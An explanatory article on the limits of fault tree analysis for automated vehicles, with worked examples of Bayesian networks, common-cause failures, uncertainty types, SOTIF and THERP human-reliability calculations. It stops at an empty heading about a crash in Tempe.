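# Limits of fault tree analysis for autonomous systems, and evidence theory combined with Bayesian networks

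## Fault trees, automated driving and three kinds of uncertainty

Fault tree analysis is a method for working out how small failures combine into an accident. An engineer starts with an outcome to avoid, such as "the car does not brake", and reasons backwards to the broken parts and mistakes that could cause it. Engineers in aerospace, nuclear power and the car industry have used it for decades. It suits automated vehicles less well, because such a vehicle can injure someone while every part works as designed. For example, a camera may not detect a pedestrian in fog. In 2020 Roman Gansch and Ahmad Adee, two researchers at the German engineering company Bosch, proposed analysing these systems with a combination of Bayesian networks and evidence theory. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them. Evidence theory lets an analyst assign belief to a set of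 possible answers without dividing it among them. The researchers aimed to separate three kinds of uncertainty that a single probability tends to blur together: randomness, imprecise knowledge, and things that nobody thought to include.

### How a fault tree works

H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in 1961, with support from M. A. Mearns, to help design the US Air Force's Minuteman missile system, according to Kabir's *An overview of Fault Tree Analysis*. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, NASA's manual by Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), says that three trees were enough for a complete overview of that system, one each for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch. An early estimate of the chance of getting Apollo astronauts to the moon and back was unacceptably low, which put NASA off quantitative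 risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

The top event is the unwanted outcome at the top of the diagram. Basic events, such as a valve sticking, a technician skipping a step or a program crashing, are at the bottom, and the analyst does not break them down further. Every event either happens or does not. Boolean gates connect the basic events to the top event. An OR gate passes a fault upwards if at least one of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate does so only if all of them occur.

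A small tree with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Let the top event be that a car does not brake for an obstacle on a given trip. This happens if the obstacle sensor fails (probability 0.0001) OR if both of the car's brake circuits fail (0.001 each). If the failures are independent, the AND gate multiplies and the OR gate adds:

- Both circuits fail: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001
- Top event: 0.0001 + 0.000001 − (0.0001 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.000101

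That is about one trip in 9,900. The subtracted term is the probability that everything fails at once, which plain addition counts twice. It is so small here that analysts usually drop it, which is called the rare event approximation. Kabir cites the NASA handbook's rule of thumb that this approximation is typically accurate enough when the basic events have probabilities below 0.1.

The most useful product of a fault tree is often its list of minimal cut sets. A cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event, and it is minimal if every event in it is necessary. The braking tree has two minimal cut sets, failure of the sensor alone and failure of both brake circuits together. Failure of the sensor and the first circuit is also a cut set, but it isn't minimal because the sensor's failure is enough. Adding up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets gives the same 0.000101,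 and the sensor accounts for 99% of it. Making each brake circuit ten times more reliable would reduce the total by about 1%, whereas adding a second, independent sensor of the same quality would reduce it roughly a hundredfold.

In larger trees the cut sets are harder to see. In an example from Kabir, the top event occurs only if two intermediate events both occur. The first occurs if X1 or X2 occurs, and the second if X3 or X1 occurs. This gives four combinations: X1 with X3, X1 with itself, X2 with X3, and X2 with X1. X1 with itself is just X1, which makes the longer combinations containing X1 redundant. Two minimal cut sets remain: X1 alone, and X2 with X3. X1 is enough to cause the top event, even though the AND gate appears to require two failures, because it is under both branches.

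The multiplication in the braking example is valid only if the two circuits fail independently, and Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that one manufacturing defect can disable several identical parts together. They also stress that a fault tree is "not a model of all possible system failures". It includes only the faults that lead to its top event and that the analyst judged realistic.

### What a Bayesian network is

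A Bayesian network also links causes to effects, but with probabilities where a fault tree has gates. It consists of variables joined by arrows. Each arrow runs from a parent to a child that depends on it, and the arrows never form a loop. A variable without parents has a plain list of probabilities for its possible states. Every other variable has a conditional table, which gives the probabilities of its states for each combination of its parents' states. Suppose that there is fog on 10% of trips, and that a detector misses a given pedestrian 20% of the time in fog and 1% of the time otherwise. An arrow runs from "fog" to "detection", and the overall chance of a miss is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.029. Fog makes a miss more likely without guaranteeing it, which is a relationship that a plain AND or OR gate cannot express. (Readers who turn to Gansch and Adee's paper should know that its running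 text prints the conditional probability the wrong way round, as parent given child. The caption of its table has the right order.)

### Malfunctions and performance limitations

Two international standards cover different aspects of the safety of a car's electronics. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions such as a burned-out chip, a broken wire, or a programming error that makes the software depart from its specification. It assumes that the function would be safe if it worked as specified. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2022), covers cases where that assumption is wrong. Its introduction gives examples of hazards in systems free from such faults. A function may perceive its surroundings incorrectly, an algorithm may cope badly with variations in sensor input, or a car may make a decision that people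 around it do not expect.

A performance limitation (the preferred term in the 2022 standard is "performance insufficiency") is a shortfall in what the system can do even when it works as built, such as a detector's inability to spot people in fog. A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns the limitation into dangerous behaviour, here the fog. The standard also covers incomplete specifications and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention because the car seems to be driving well. A separate standard covers hacking.

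Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, is a real case. In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 vehicles because their software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Cars in San Francisco and Phoenix had driven past ramp-closure signs into closed zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. At the end of November the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

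Neither recall concerned a worn or broken part. Waymo described the June problem as "an area of improvement regarding performance around freeway construction zones", which is close to the vocabulary of SOTIF. A sensor with a failure probability of 0.0001 breaks in one car without affecting the rest of the fleet, whereas the regulator found the June weakness in every recalled vehicle. The weakness was present on every trip and became dangerous when a car met a closed lane.

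A car that cannot read a closure sign could be described as having a design fault, which ISO 26262 already covers as a systematic fault. ISO accepts this reading as possible but treats the problem separately because the remedy differs. Correcting deviations from the specification does not help when a car meets its specification and is still dangerous. The boundary between the two standards is therefore partly a matter of convention, and it may be hard to tell from the outside which one a given recall falls under.

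*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes how ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not hazardous. The goal is to shrink the two hazardous areas. Engineers can test a known hazardous scenario and change the system until the risk is acceptable. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to deal with because someone has to find them first.

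### Why open roads have no complete specification

Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, another Bosch paper, explain why engineers cannot empty the unknown area by listing everything that can happen on a road, specifying the right behaviour for each case, and checking the car against the list. They describe a product by its purpose (driving itself on a motorway, say), its context (German motorways by day) and its technical realisation, and they argue that nobody can write down any of the three completely.

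The context contains endlessly many features and interactions, and new ones appear after the car is on sale. The purpose rests on unstated expectations. People can usually say how a car should behave in a situation described to them, but nobody can identify all the relevant situations in advance. The realisation is a complex system whose behaviour emerges from interactions among its components. Context, purpose and realisation also depend on one another. Metal structures at the roadside matter to a car that uses radar, for example, while heat radiation is probably irrelevant until someone fits a sensor that responds to it. An engineer therefore cannot determine which road conditions are relevant before choosing the sensors.

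A car can therefore pass every check against its specification and still not do what people wanted from it. Poddey and colleagues distinguish verification, which compares the product with a written description, from validation, which checks whether that description captured the need.

Adee's doctoral thesis, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (2023), written at Bosch, gives two examples. E-scooters were not part of road traffic a decade earlier. Volvo reported that its system for detecting large animals could not detect kangaroos in Australia, because they move irregularly.

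Machine learning is only partly to blame for the uncertainty in automated driving. In *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), Nolte, Salem and colleagues grant that neural networks bring problems of their own, such as opaque inner workings and outputs that can change sharply after slight changes in the input. But they mainly argue that the uncertainty of the open road affects any automated vehicle, however it is built. Even a car that ran entirely on hand-written rules would meet situations its developers had not foreseen. They think developers can reduce this uncertainty but never eliminate it, so they call for monitoring in the field and a readiness to ground a fleet in severe cases. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion more formally. Software can check that a behaviour specification is unambiguous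 within a given set of scenarios, but nobody has yet proved that such a set is sufficient.

### Aleatory, epistemic and ontological uncertainty

Gansch and Adee started from this gap in the specification. Safety engineers commonly describe breakdowns with a scheme from the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie and his colleagues. A fault, such as a faulty memory cell, causes an error in the state of the system, and the error may lead to a failure, which is a departure from correct service. The scheme depends on knowing what correct service is, so where the specification has a gap, it is unclear whether a fault or a failure has occurred at all. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023), written for the 2020 Design, Automation and Test in Europe conference and posted on arXiv in 2023, extends Laprie's taxonomy to cover uncertainty as a threat in its own right. It also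 adapts Laprie's four ways of coping with faults (prevention, removal, tolerance and forecasting). The paper illustrates removal with a small safety analysis of a camera, in which it proposes combining evidence theory with Bayesian networks.

Their taxonomy concerns models, a word they use broadly to include equations, engineering diagrams and fault trees. Developers act on a model of the car and its surroundings, and the uncertainty lies in how that model relates to reality. To explain the types, they imagine a universe that contains only two planets.

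If planets are modeled as point masses, Newton's laws and the planets' starting positions and velocities determine every later position exactly. An observer could instead record where the planets are at many moments and tabulate how often each one appears in each region of space. Both models describe the same planets, but only the table involves chance. Whether something counts as random therefore depends partly on the chosen model, except where physics sets limits, as in quantum mechanics.

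**Aleatory uncertainty** is the randomness that remains within a chosen probabilistic model. If the table gives a 30% chance of finding a planet in some region, the observer cannot say whether it is there now. More sightings do not remove this uncertainty, because even a perfect table would give 30%. Removing it requires a different kind of model.

**Epistemic uncertainty** is a known lack of knowledge about the model's accuracy or its parameters. Real planets are lumpy, so equations that treat them as points are slightly wrong. A better calculation would need a map of the mass inside each planet, and that map may not exist. The table of frequencies is also inexact because it comes from a limited number of sightings. This error shrinks at a known rate as independent sightings accumulate. For an estimate of 30%, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points after 100 sightings and about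 0.46 after 10,000.

**Ontological uncertainty** is complete ignorance of something relevant that the model leaves out. One day the planets move in a way that neither the equations nor the table allows, because there is a third planet. Every earlier observation had supported the belief that there were two, and more sightings to refine the old table would only have made the observer more confident in it. The remedy is to notice the anomaly and add another body to the model. The term comes from ontology, the philosophical study of what exists, and is unrelated to the "ontologies" of computer science, which are formal databases of concepts.

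The kangaroo example shows that this ignorance is relative to a model, since Australian drivers already knew about kangaroos. Adee still treats the case as ontological uncertainty because the detection system did not account for the way the animal moves. If the developers knew that their detector was imperfect with unusual animals, however, the gap was arguably epistemic. Gansch and Adee admit that the boundary is blurred. Their rule of thumb is that epistemic uncertainty concerns how accurate a model is and ontological uncertainty whether it is correct, and that a new observation is more surprising in the second case.

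They suggest conditional entropy, a measure from information theory, as a formal expression of this surprise. It is the average amount of information about the system that is still missing once the model is given:

H(system | model) = −Σ p(s, m) log₂ p(s | m)

Here s runs over the states of the system and m over the states of the model. The quantity is zero if the model always fixes the state exactly, and one bit if it always leaves two equally likely possibilities. The definition is reasonable, but it is hard to see how a safety engineer could use it to measure ontological uncertainty, because the sum covers only a list of states and the third planet is not on that list.

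Not everyone accepts the third category. *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1*, from the institute for cognitive systems at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, recognises only two types of uncertainty, aleatoric (another spelling of aleatory) and epistemic. It places lack of awareness on a separate scale of degree, which runs from no uncertainty, through knowing that one lacks knowledge, to being unable to find out. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) goes further and treats even the two-way distinction as helpful but not crucial, because probability theory can combine both kinds in a single estimate of risk. Its example is a car's wheel diameters, which are uncertain when the car starts and are then determined by measurements taken while driving.

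The disagreement with Fraunhofer looks mostly like one of labels, since both schemes have a separate category for things that nobody is aware of. The second objection has more substance, and for wheel diameters it seems right. The analyst knows that the quantity exists, can put a probability distribution on it, and can narrow that distribution with data. Nobody can put a distribution on a third planet until someone suspects it exists. Gansch and Adee defend their extra category by arguing that the remedies differ. Epistemic uncertainty, they argue, calls for more observation and refinement of the existing model, while ontological uncertainty calls for a wider study of the car's surroundings. That seems a good enough reason to separate the two in a safety analysis, even if some cases will always be hard to sort.

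## What AND and OR gates leave out, and what a Bayesian network adds

In one short paragraph of their 2020 paper, Gansch and Adee object that fault tree analysis focuses on failures, which leaves little room for human factors or for how well a system normally performs. They also object that its gates make every link between cause and effect deterministic. In his thesis, Adee adds that fault trees treat basic events as independent. ISO 21448 also refers engineers to cause tree analysis, an adaptation of fault tree analysis for finding triggering conditions. Adee points out that the standard gives no reason to think the adaptation avoids these assumptions.

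Engineers have found remedies for all three problems, some within fault tree analysis itself, so the case for a Bayesian network depends on what those remedies don't solve.

### Performance comes in degrees

The yes/no events of a fault tree suit a fuse well, but a pedestrian detector less so. A car travelling at 50 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop, so an engineer might define failure as first detecting a pedestrian less than 19 metres away. Detecting the pedestrian at 15 metres and never detecting the pedestrian would both count as failures, but the car hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h in the first case and 50 km/h in the second.

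*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW assessed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. It treats each sensor's detection distance as a continuous quantity, because a pass/fail threshold would count a late detection as a total failure of the sensor and so overstate the risk.

A threshold can also hide risk. Suppose the detector picks up the pedestrian at 20 metres, which meets the 19-metre requirement, but a wet road reduces the braking to 6 metres per second squared. The car hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h, yet no basic event has occurred, because the brakes work and the detector met its requirement. An analyst could add "wet road" to the tree, since fault trees have a symbol for normal events that are not faults. But the tree would still treat the road as either wet or dry, and the amount of water on it matters.

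A Bayesian network can give a variable as many states as the analyst likes, such as dry, damp, wet and flooded. In principle it can also use continuous quantities, but Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, explain that these need a lot of data and computing power, so analysts usually sort them into categories or describe them with a standard formula. Adee warns that sorting into categories loses information, so the network reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Human behaviour raises the same difficulty, because a driver's attention also comes in degrees.

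An electrical component can fail open, so that no current passes, or fail short, so that too much does. Portinale and Bobbio note in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (presented in 1999, put online in 2013) that a fault tree has to represent these as two separate events and then needs a non-standard gate to rule out both occurring at once. In a Bayesian network, the component is one variable with three states: working, failed open and failed short.

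### Causes that do not guarantee their effects

An AND or OR gate cannot represent a cause that only makes its effect more likely, as the fog example showed. Adee gives a similar example, in which strong light may make a sensor miss an object on one occasion and not on the next.

Gates are just as rigid in the other direction, because they make the output impossible if the listed causes are absent. Gansch and colleagues encountered this limit when they modelled the same system as a fault tree and as a Bayesian network. The system has two sensors and software that fuses their results. Small or hidden objects impair the first sensor, while dense traffic and distant objects impair the second. The numbers in the models are illustrative and do not come from a real vehicle.

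They then calculated the "risk reduction worth" of each condition, which is the probability of the top event divided by what that probability would be if the condition never occurred. In the fault tree, dense traffic and distant objects each had an infinite risk reduction worth, because removing either one would bring the probability of a miss to zero. In the network, the second sensor could also miss an object in lighter traffic, though less often, and the figures fell to 3.59 for dense traffic and 2.31 for distant objects.

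An analyst could avoid the infinities by adding a basic event for "any other reason the second sensor misses", but the tree would then treat those reasons as independent of traffic and distance.

The researchers also made the final gate probabilistic. If both sensors miss an object, the fused result misses it with probability 0.95 instead of 1. If only one sensor misses it, the probability is 0.0001 instead of 0. They justify this by noting that their model describes whole objects in a camera picture and not the bits and pixels, so it always leaves out some of what decides the outcome.

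### Failures with a common cause

Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate requires independent inputs, and weather can easily make them dependent. Suppose a car has two sensors and overlooks an object only if both miss it. Each sensor misses an object with probability 0.01 in dry weather and 0.2 in rain, and it rains on 10% of trips. These are the figures from the earlier fog example, with rain in place of fog, so each sensor's overall miss rate is again 0.029. Given the weather, the sensors miss objects independently.

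- Both miss, according to an AND gate with independent inputs: 0.029 × 0.029 ≈ 0.00084
- Both miss, taking each kind of weather separately: 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00409

The true figure is almost five times the AND gate's because both sensors are more likely to miss objects in rain. If one sensor has missed an object, it is probably raining, and the chance that the other has missed it too is about 14% instead of 2.9%. Neither sensor is broken, so an engineer looking for a shared defective part would find nothing.

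The error also distorts design decisions. A third sensor of the same kind appears to reduce the chance that all three miss to 0.000024, but the true figure is 0.0008, about 33 times higher. Halving each sensor's miss rate in dry weather appears to cut double misses by 29%, but actually cuts them by less than 2%. Halving the miss rate in rain cuts them by 73%. The fault tree contains only the overall miss rate of 0.029, so an engineer can't tell from it that reducing misses in rain would help most.

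*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives more realistic cases. Radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) use different physical principles, but both can have trouble telling a stationary object from the background. A slippery road can affect both a car's steering and the braking that is supposed to stop the car safely when steering fails. Engineers can often block common causes of hardware and software faults by technical means, such as keeping components from interfering with one another. According to the framework, using different sensor principles can weaken common influences on performance but not eliminate them.

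Independence is attractive because it saves a great deal of testing. In one of the framework's examples, three sensors vote on whether to brake for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 encounters the sensors have missed 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. From these counts the framework estimates miss probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors are independent, the vote fails with probability

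p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

Testing the whole system to reach the same estimate would take about 100,000 stops without a failure, or 100 times as much data. The framework assumes independence only for a first analysis, and the rain example shows why. If the sensors tend to miss the same pedestrians, much of the hundredfold reduction in data is not real.

The error is not always so large. In the network by Gansch and colleagues, dense traffic is also a common cause, since it impairs the second sensor directly and hides objects from the first. Their tables give a probability of 0.000193 that both sensors miss an object, against 0.000183 if the sensors were independent. The difference is only about 6% because dense traffic makes the second sensor roughly eight times as likely to miss an object as light traffic does, but barely affects the first (1.6% against 1.4%). Analysts have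 to estimate the dependence to know whether they can safely ignore it.

### Turning a fault tree into a Bayesian network

Bobbio and Portinale (2001), in *Improving the analysis of dependable systems by mapping fault trees*, showed how to convert any fault tree into a Bayesian network, using a redundant computer with several processors as their example. The steps are the same in their earlier paper:

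1. Each basic event becomes a variable without parents, with the states "occurs" and "does not occur" and the same probability as in the tree. An event that appears in several places in the tree becomes a single variable.
2. Each gate becomes a variable too, with arrows running into it from its inputs.
3. Each gate's rule becomes a conditional table made up entirely of 0s and 1s.

At this point the network is the fault tree in another notation. For the two sensors it has three variables: whether sensor A misses the object, whether sensor B misses it, and whether the system misses it. It gives the same 0.00084 as the AND gate, but the analyst can now change things that a gate keeps fixed.

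The table for the AND gate is one of them. Suppose that the fusion software sometimes discards an object that only one sensor has reported, and that this happens in 1% of such cases. The analyst replaces two of the 0s with 0.01:

| Sensor A | Sensor B | System overlooks the object (AND gate) | System overlooks the object (softened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| misses | misses | 1 | 1 |
| misses | detects | 0 | 0.01 |
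| detects | misses | 0 | 0.01 |
| detects | detects | 0 | 0 |

With independent sensors, this raises the probability that the system overlooks the object from 0.00084 to 0.0014.

The analyst can also add "rain" as a variable with an arrow to each sensor. A small table then replaces each sensor's single miss probability of 0.029, giving 0.01 for dry weather and 0.2 for rain. The chance that both sensors miss is now correctly calculated as 0.00409, and the chance that the system overlooks the object is 0.0046 once the 1% of discarded reports is included.

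An analyst has to add rain to the Bayesian network and draw its arrows. Leaving an arrow out assumes independence, just as multiplying probabilities at an AND gate does. The network's advantage is that the analyst can correct this assumption when evidence against it turns up, without rebuilding the rest of the model.

Missing arrows also keep the model small. Ahmed's lecture at the Politecnico di Milano, *Bayesian Networks for Reliability and Risk Analysis*, includes a network of five yes/no variables that needs 10 probabilities. Describing the same variables without independence assumptions takes 31. A network for monitoring patients in intensive care has 37 variables and 509 probabilities, whereas the full description would take at least 2³⁷, or about 137 billion.

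The probability tables that replace AND and OR gates can become large, so Portinale and Bobbio recommend a shortcut called the noisy gate. In their example, a control system goes down if its voting unit, processing channels, or power supply fails. Suppose a spare power supply shared with other systems is available 30% of the time. A power failure then brings the system down with probability 0.7. For a noisy OR gate, the analyst estimates one such probability for each cause, assumes the causes act independently, and calculates the rest of the table. With ten yes/no causes, the analyst estimates ten numbers instead of 1,024.

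Noisy gates can also include a "leak", a small probability that the output occurs even when none of the listed causes is present. A leak of 0.0001 raises the 0.7 in the example to 0.70003. The leak covers causes the analyst left out, but someone still has to choose its size.

Once the tables contain numbers between 0 and 1, the network loses minimal cut sets, because hardly any combination of events is strictly enough to cause the top event. Portinale and Bobbio accept that the notion no longer makes sense in such a model. As a substitute, Gansch and colleagues set two conditions at a time and calculate how many times more likely a miss becomes than under normal conditions. The worst pair in their example, a largely hidden object in dense traffic, makes a miss about 32 times more likely. Engineers can work from the resulting ranking, though it is less simple than a list of events that must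 not happen together.

### Reasoning from effects to causes

A Bayesian network can also run backwards, from an observed effect to its probable causes. If both sensors have missed an object, the probability that it was raining is the share of double misses that happen in rain:

P(rain | both miss) = 0.004 / 0.00409 ≈ 0.978

The probability of rain is 0.1 before any miss is known, and 0.02 / 0.029, or about 0.69, once one sensor is known to have missed. An engineer with a log of double misses but no weather record would know to check for rain first.

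Portinale and Bobbio show what a Bayesian network adds for a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer with three parallel channels and a voter that follows the majority. After 400,000 hours of operation, the probability that the system has failed is about 0.22. If we don't know whether the system has failed, a channel's input unit is slightly more likely to have failed than its output unit (0.106 against 0.093). If we know that it has, the output unit is more likely to have failed (0.204 against 0.172), because the input side has more redundancy, so a failure there is less likely to bring the system down.

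The controller has 59 minimal cut sets, and the most probable explanations of a failure mostly match them. But the eighteenth most probable explanation is that all three processors have failed and everything else works. Two failed processors are enough to cause a failure, so this is not a minimal cut set, and a repair crew would not find it in the list of cut sets. Portinale and Bobbio grant that the probability of each cut set after a failure is easy to compute, but say that fault tree tools usually don't report it.

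Reasoning backwards from a miss shows which conditions accompany it, but does not by itself show what would happen if engineers changed those conditions. Gansch and colleagues give an example in which a camera-based detector misses 5.5% of objects overall but, according to their tables, only 4.8% of brightly lit ones. The rate is lower for bright objects because they are more common on sunny days, when the detector does better anyway. If the weather stays as it is and only the light changes, strong light raises the miss rate to 5.85%. In the example, image processing that favours high brightness makes the detector slightly worse (5.66%), while a shift towards medium brightness makes it slightly better (5.39%).

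Weather here influences both the light and the detector, which makes it a confounder. To calculate the effect of setting a variable, which can differ from the effect of observing it, the analyst needs a network whose arrows run from cause to effect. An ordinary Bayesian network does not require causal arrows, because reversing them leaves its predictions unchanged as long as the tables match. A fault tree with independent basic events avoids the mistake of confusing setting with observing, since both have the same effect on the top event.

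### What extended fault trees can repair

The comparison so far has used only the simplest kind of fault tree, which is not quite fair. Analysts have known for decades that its assumptions can fail, and they can choose from several extensions.

**Common-cause factors** let a fault tree account for dependence between failures. Adee mentions beta factors. Roughly, this method assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures also affects its twin and that the rest are independent. For the two sensors, a β of 0.12 gives 0.12 × 0.029 + (0.88 × 0.029)² ≈ 0.0041, so the fault tree reaches the true figure with one extra parameter.

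The beta factor doesn't include the reason the sensors miss together. Suppose the manufacturer now sells the car in a region where it rains on 1% of trips. Each sensor's overall miss rate falls to 0.0119, and with the old β the tree gives 0.0015 for a double miss, but the true figure is 0.0005. An analyst can update the network by changing only the probability of rain, while updating the fault tree takes a new β and therefore new data on double misses. This matters much less if the double misses come from a manufacturing defect in identical sensors, because the sensors have the same defect wherever the car is sold.

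Conditioning events let a fault tree represent an uncertain link between cause and effect. An INHIBIT gate, as Kabir describes it, passes on its input only when a stated condition holds. The input could be rain, with probability 0.1, and the condition "the rain defeats sensor A", with probability 0.2. The analyst can give each sensor one route to a miss through rain and another through dry weather. The two sensors' routes combine in four ways, but the analyst strikes out two because they require rain and dry weather on the same trip. If each sensor has a 0.01 probability of a miss in dry weather, the other two give a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00409 that both sensors miss.

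A fault tree can reproduce the network's answer exactly, but the analyst has to think of rain, put the same event under both sensors, and remove the impossible combinations. A network with a two-state weather variable never creates those combinations. Handling one condition in the tree by hand is manageable. But basic events have no causes within the tree, so the method becomes awkward when conditions influence one another, as when dense traffic makes it more likely that an object is hidden. Adee also notes that the literature makes only limited use of INHIBIT gates.

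Dynamic fault trees address timing, a limitation that the rain example does not cover. Kabir's example is a system with a main component A and two backups, B and C. One monitor switches on B if A fails, and a second monitor switches on C if B fails.

In a standard fault tree, the system fails if A and the first monitor both fail. This is too pessimistic, because the monitor's failure does no harm if it comes after B has taken over. The tree also treats the components as all lost only if A, B and C all fail. This is too optimistic. If B fails unnoticed while on standby, the second monitor never detects a loss of output from B and never switches on C. The system is then lost as soon as A fails, even though C still works.

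Dynamic fault trees add gates for such cases. A priority AND gate requires its inputs to occur in a given order. A SPARE gate brings in backups one after another and can give a backup a lower failure rate while it is idle. A functional dependency gate makes several components fail with certainty when something they rely on fails, such as a common power supply. Portinale and Bobbio describe a power supply that can fail by over-voltage and then damages a processor two times out of three. The functional dependency gate cannot represent that probability, but a Bayesian network can include it as one entry in a table.

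Like AND and OR gates, an ordinary Bayesian network does not represent time, which gives dynamic fault trees an advantage over it. Dynamic Bayesian networks add timing by repeating the variables at successive moments. Bobbio, Codetta Raiteri and colleagues (2008), in *RADYBAN*, present software that analyses a dynamic fault tree by converting it into a dynamic Bayesian network.

**Probabilistic gates** replace a gate's certainty with a probability, much as the softened table does. Gansch and Adee acknowledge work in this direction but think it still can't represent the more general dependencies in complex systems. A fault tree with probabilistic gates, multi-state basic events and links between those events is in effect a Bayesian network. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* calls the step from one to the other straightforward, and recommends fault trees for early indications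 of risk and networks for the details. Other extensions, such as fuzzy fault trees, keep the gates unchanged but allow imprecise probabilities.

These extensions largely fix the problems caused by assuming certainty and independence, when the analyst already knows what the dependence is. They do less to represent degrees of performance, since their events still either happen or do not. For an automated vehicle that is probably the more serious gap, because almost every sensor works to some degree almost all the time.

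### What the network still needs

Every entry in a conditional table is a single number, and the result can depend heavily on it. In the rain example, the chance of a double miss is 0.00409 if each sensor misses 20% of objects in rain. It falls to 0.0011 if the true rate is 10% and rises to 0.0091 if it is 30%, an eightfold range. The table also has no place to record where the 20% came from. Two misses in 10 encounters and 200 in 1,000 both give 20%, but the standard error is about 13 percentage points in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

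The framework for BMW's system uses a partial solution from probability theory. It gives each sensor a distribution over possible miss rates instead of a fixed rate, and the distribution narrows as test data accumulate. This is why the sensor with no misses in 1,000 encounters received a rate of 1/1002 and not zero. The method works well when there are plenty of test data, but when there are none, the analyst still has to choose a starting distribution.

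The tables also need many entries. Gansch and Adee concede that a table grows exponentially with the number of parents. If five conditions affect a sensor and each has three states, its table has 3⁵ = 243 rows, and many of those combinations will be too rare to appear in the test data. Noisy gates reduce the number of entries needed only if the causes act independently. The calculations can be slow too, and Ahmed notes that no known procedure is efficient for every Bayesian network, although good ones exist for particular families of networks.

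The network also needs the right list of states. Suppose "rain" covers light rain on 8% of trips, when each sensor misses 10% of objects, and heavy rain on 2%, when each misses 60%. The average miss rate in rain is still 20%, and each sensor's overall miss rate is still 0.029, so any test of a single sensor that records only "rain" or "dry" gives the same results as before. But the chance of a double miss is now 0.0081, about twice the earlier figure, because misses cluster in heavy rain, which the two-state model doesn't separate from light rain.

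Light and heavy rain both fall under the network's "rain" state, but fog falls under none of its states. Suppose that fog occurs on 1% of trips, that each sensor misses half of all objects in it, and that no test drive encountered it. The weather variable has only the states "dry" and "rain", whose probabilities add up to 1, so fog has a probability of zero. The network gives 0.0041 for a double miss, while the true figure is about 0.0066. As with the third planet, more observations in dry weather and rain would only make the wrong answer look more precise.

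## Human performance in fault trees and Bayesian networks

Gansch and Adee's complaint that fault trees leave little room for human factors needs some qualification, because nuclear engineers have included human actions in fault trees since the 1970s. The engineers' methods, however, suit an operator following a written procedure in a control room much better than a person sitting in a self-driving car.

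Human reliability analysis studies how much people contribute to a system's risk. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, trace it to work on aircraft weapons at Sandia National Laboratories in the 1950s. They cite a 1985 estimate that human error accounts for 50 to 70% of the risk at nuclear power plants. By that estimate, a fault tree that covered only equipment failures would leave out at least half of the risk.

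The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and his colleagues developed at Sandia National Laboratories. Its standard text is Sandia's 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. An analyst breaks a job into steps, lists the ways a person could get each step wrong, and looks up a probability for each error. "Operator skips the step" can then be a basic event in a fault tree, just like "valve sticks". Kelly and Boring note that people, unlike machines, have bad days, so the analyst adjusts the probability for performance-shaping factors, conditions that make errors more or less likely, such as stress, experience and the layout of the controls.

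### A THERP calculation

Suppose a nuclear plant has a small coolant leak and an operator is working through a long emergency procedure with no boxes to tick. THERP gives a probability of 0.01 that the operator skips any particular step, with a plausible range from about 0.003 to 0.03. Under moderately high stress, THERP doubles this to 0.02 for a simple step such as turning a switch, and multiplies it by five for a task that involves monitoring or making decisions.

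A second operator might notice the omission. If the second operator overlooks it with probability 0.02, independently of the first, the chance that both go wrong is only 0.0004. But people who work side by side often share the same information and assumptions, and one may trust the other to have done the job properly. THERP therefore raises the second probability:

P(second error | first error) = d + (1 − d) × k

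Here k is the probability of the second error on its own, and d is the degree of dependence between the two. THERP has five levels of dependence. With k = 0.02 they give:

| Dependence | d | Second operator overlooks the error | Both go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.069 | 0.0014 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.16 | 0.0032 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.51 | 0.0102 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |

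THERP recommends assuming high dependence between two reactor operators working together. The second operator then only halves the risk, whereas an independent one would reduce it fiftyfold.

The probability of human error also depends on the time available. THERP has a curve for the probability that the crew has still not diagnosed a problem a given time after the alarm. SPAR-H, a simpler method that nuclear analysts also use, starts with an error probability of 0.001 for an action. It multiplies this by 10 if there is barely enough time, and by 0.1 if there is at least five times as much time as the action needs.

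### The crash in Tempe

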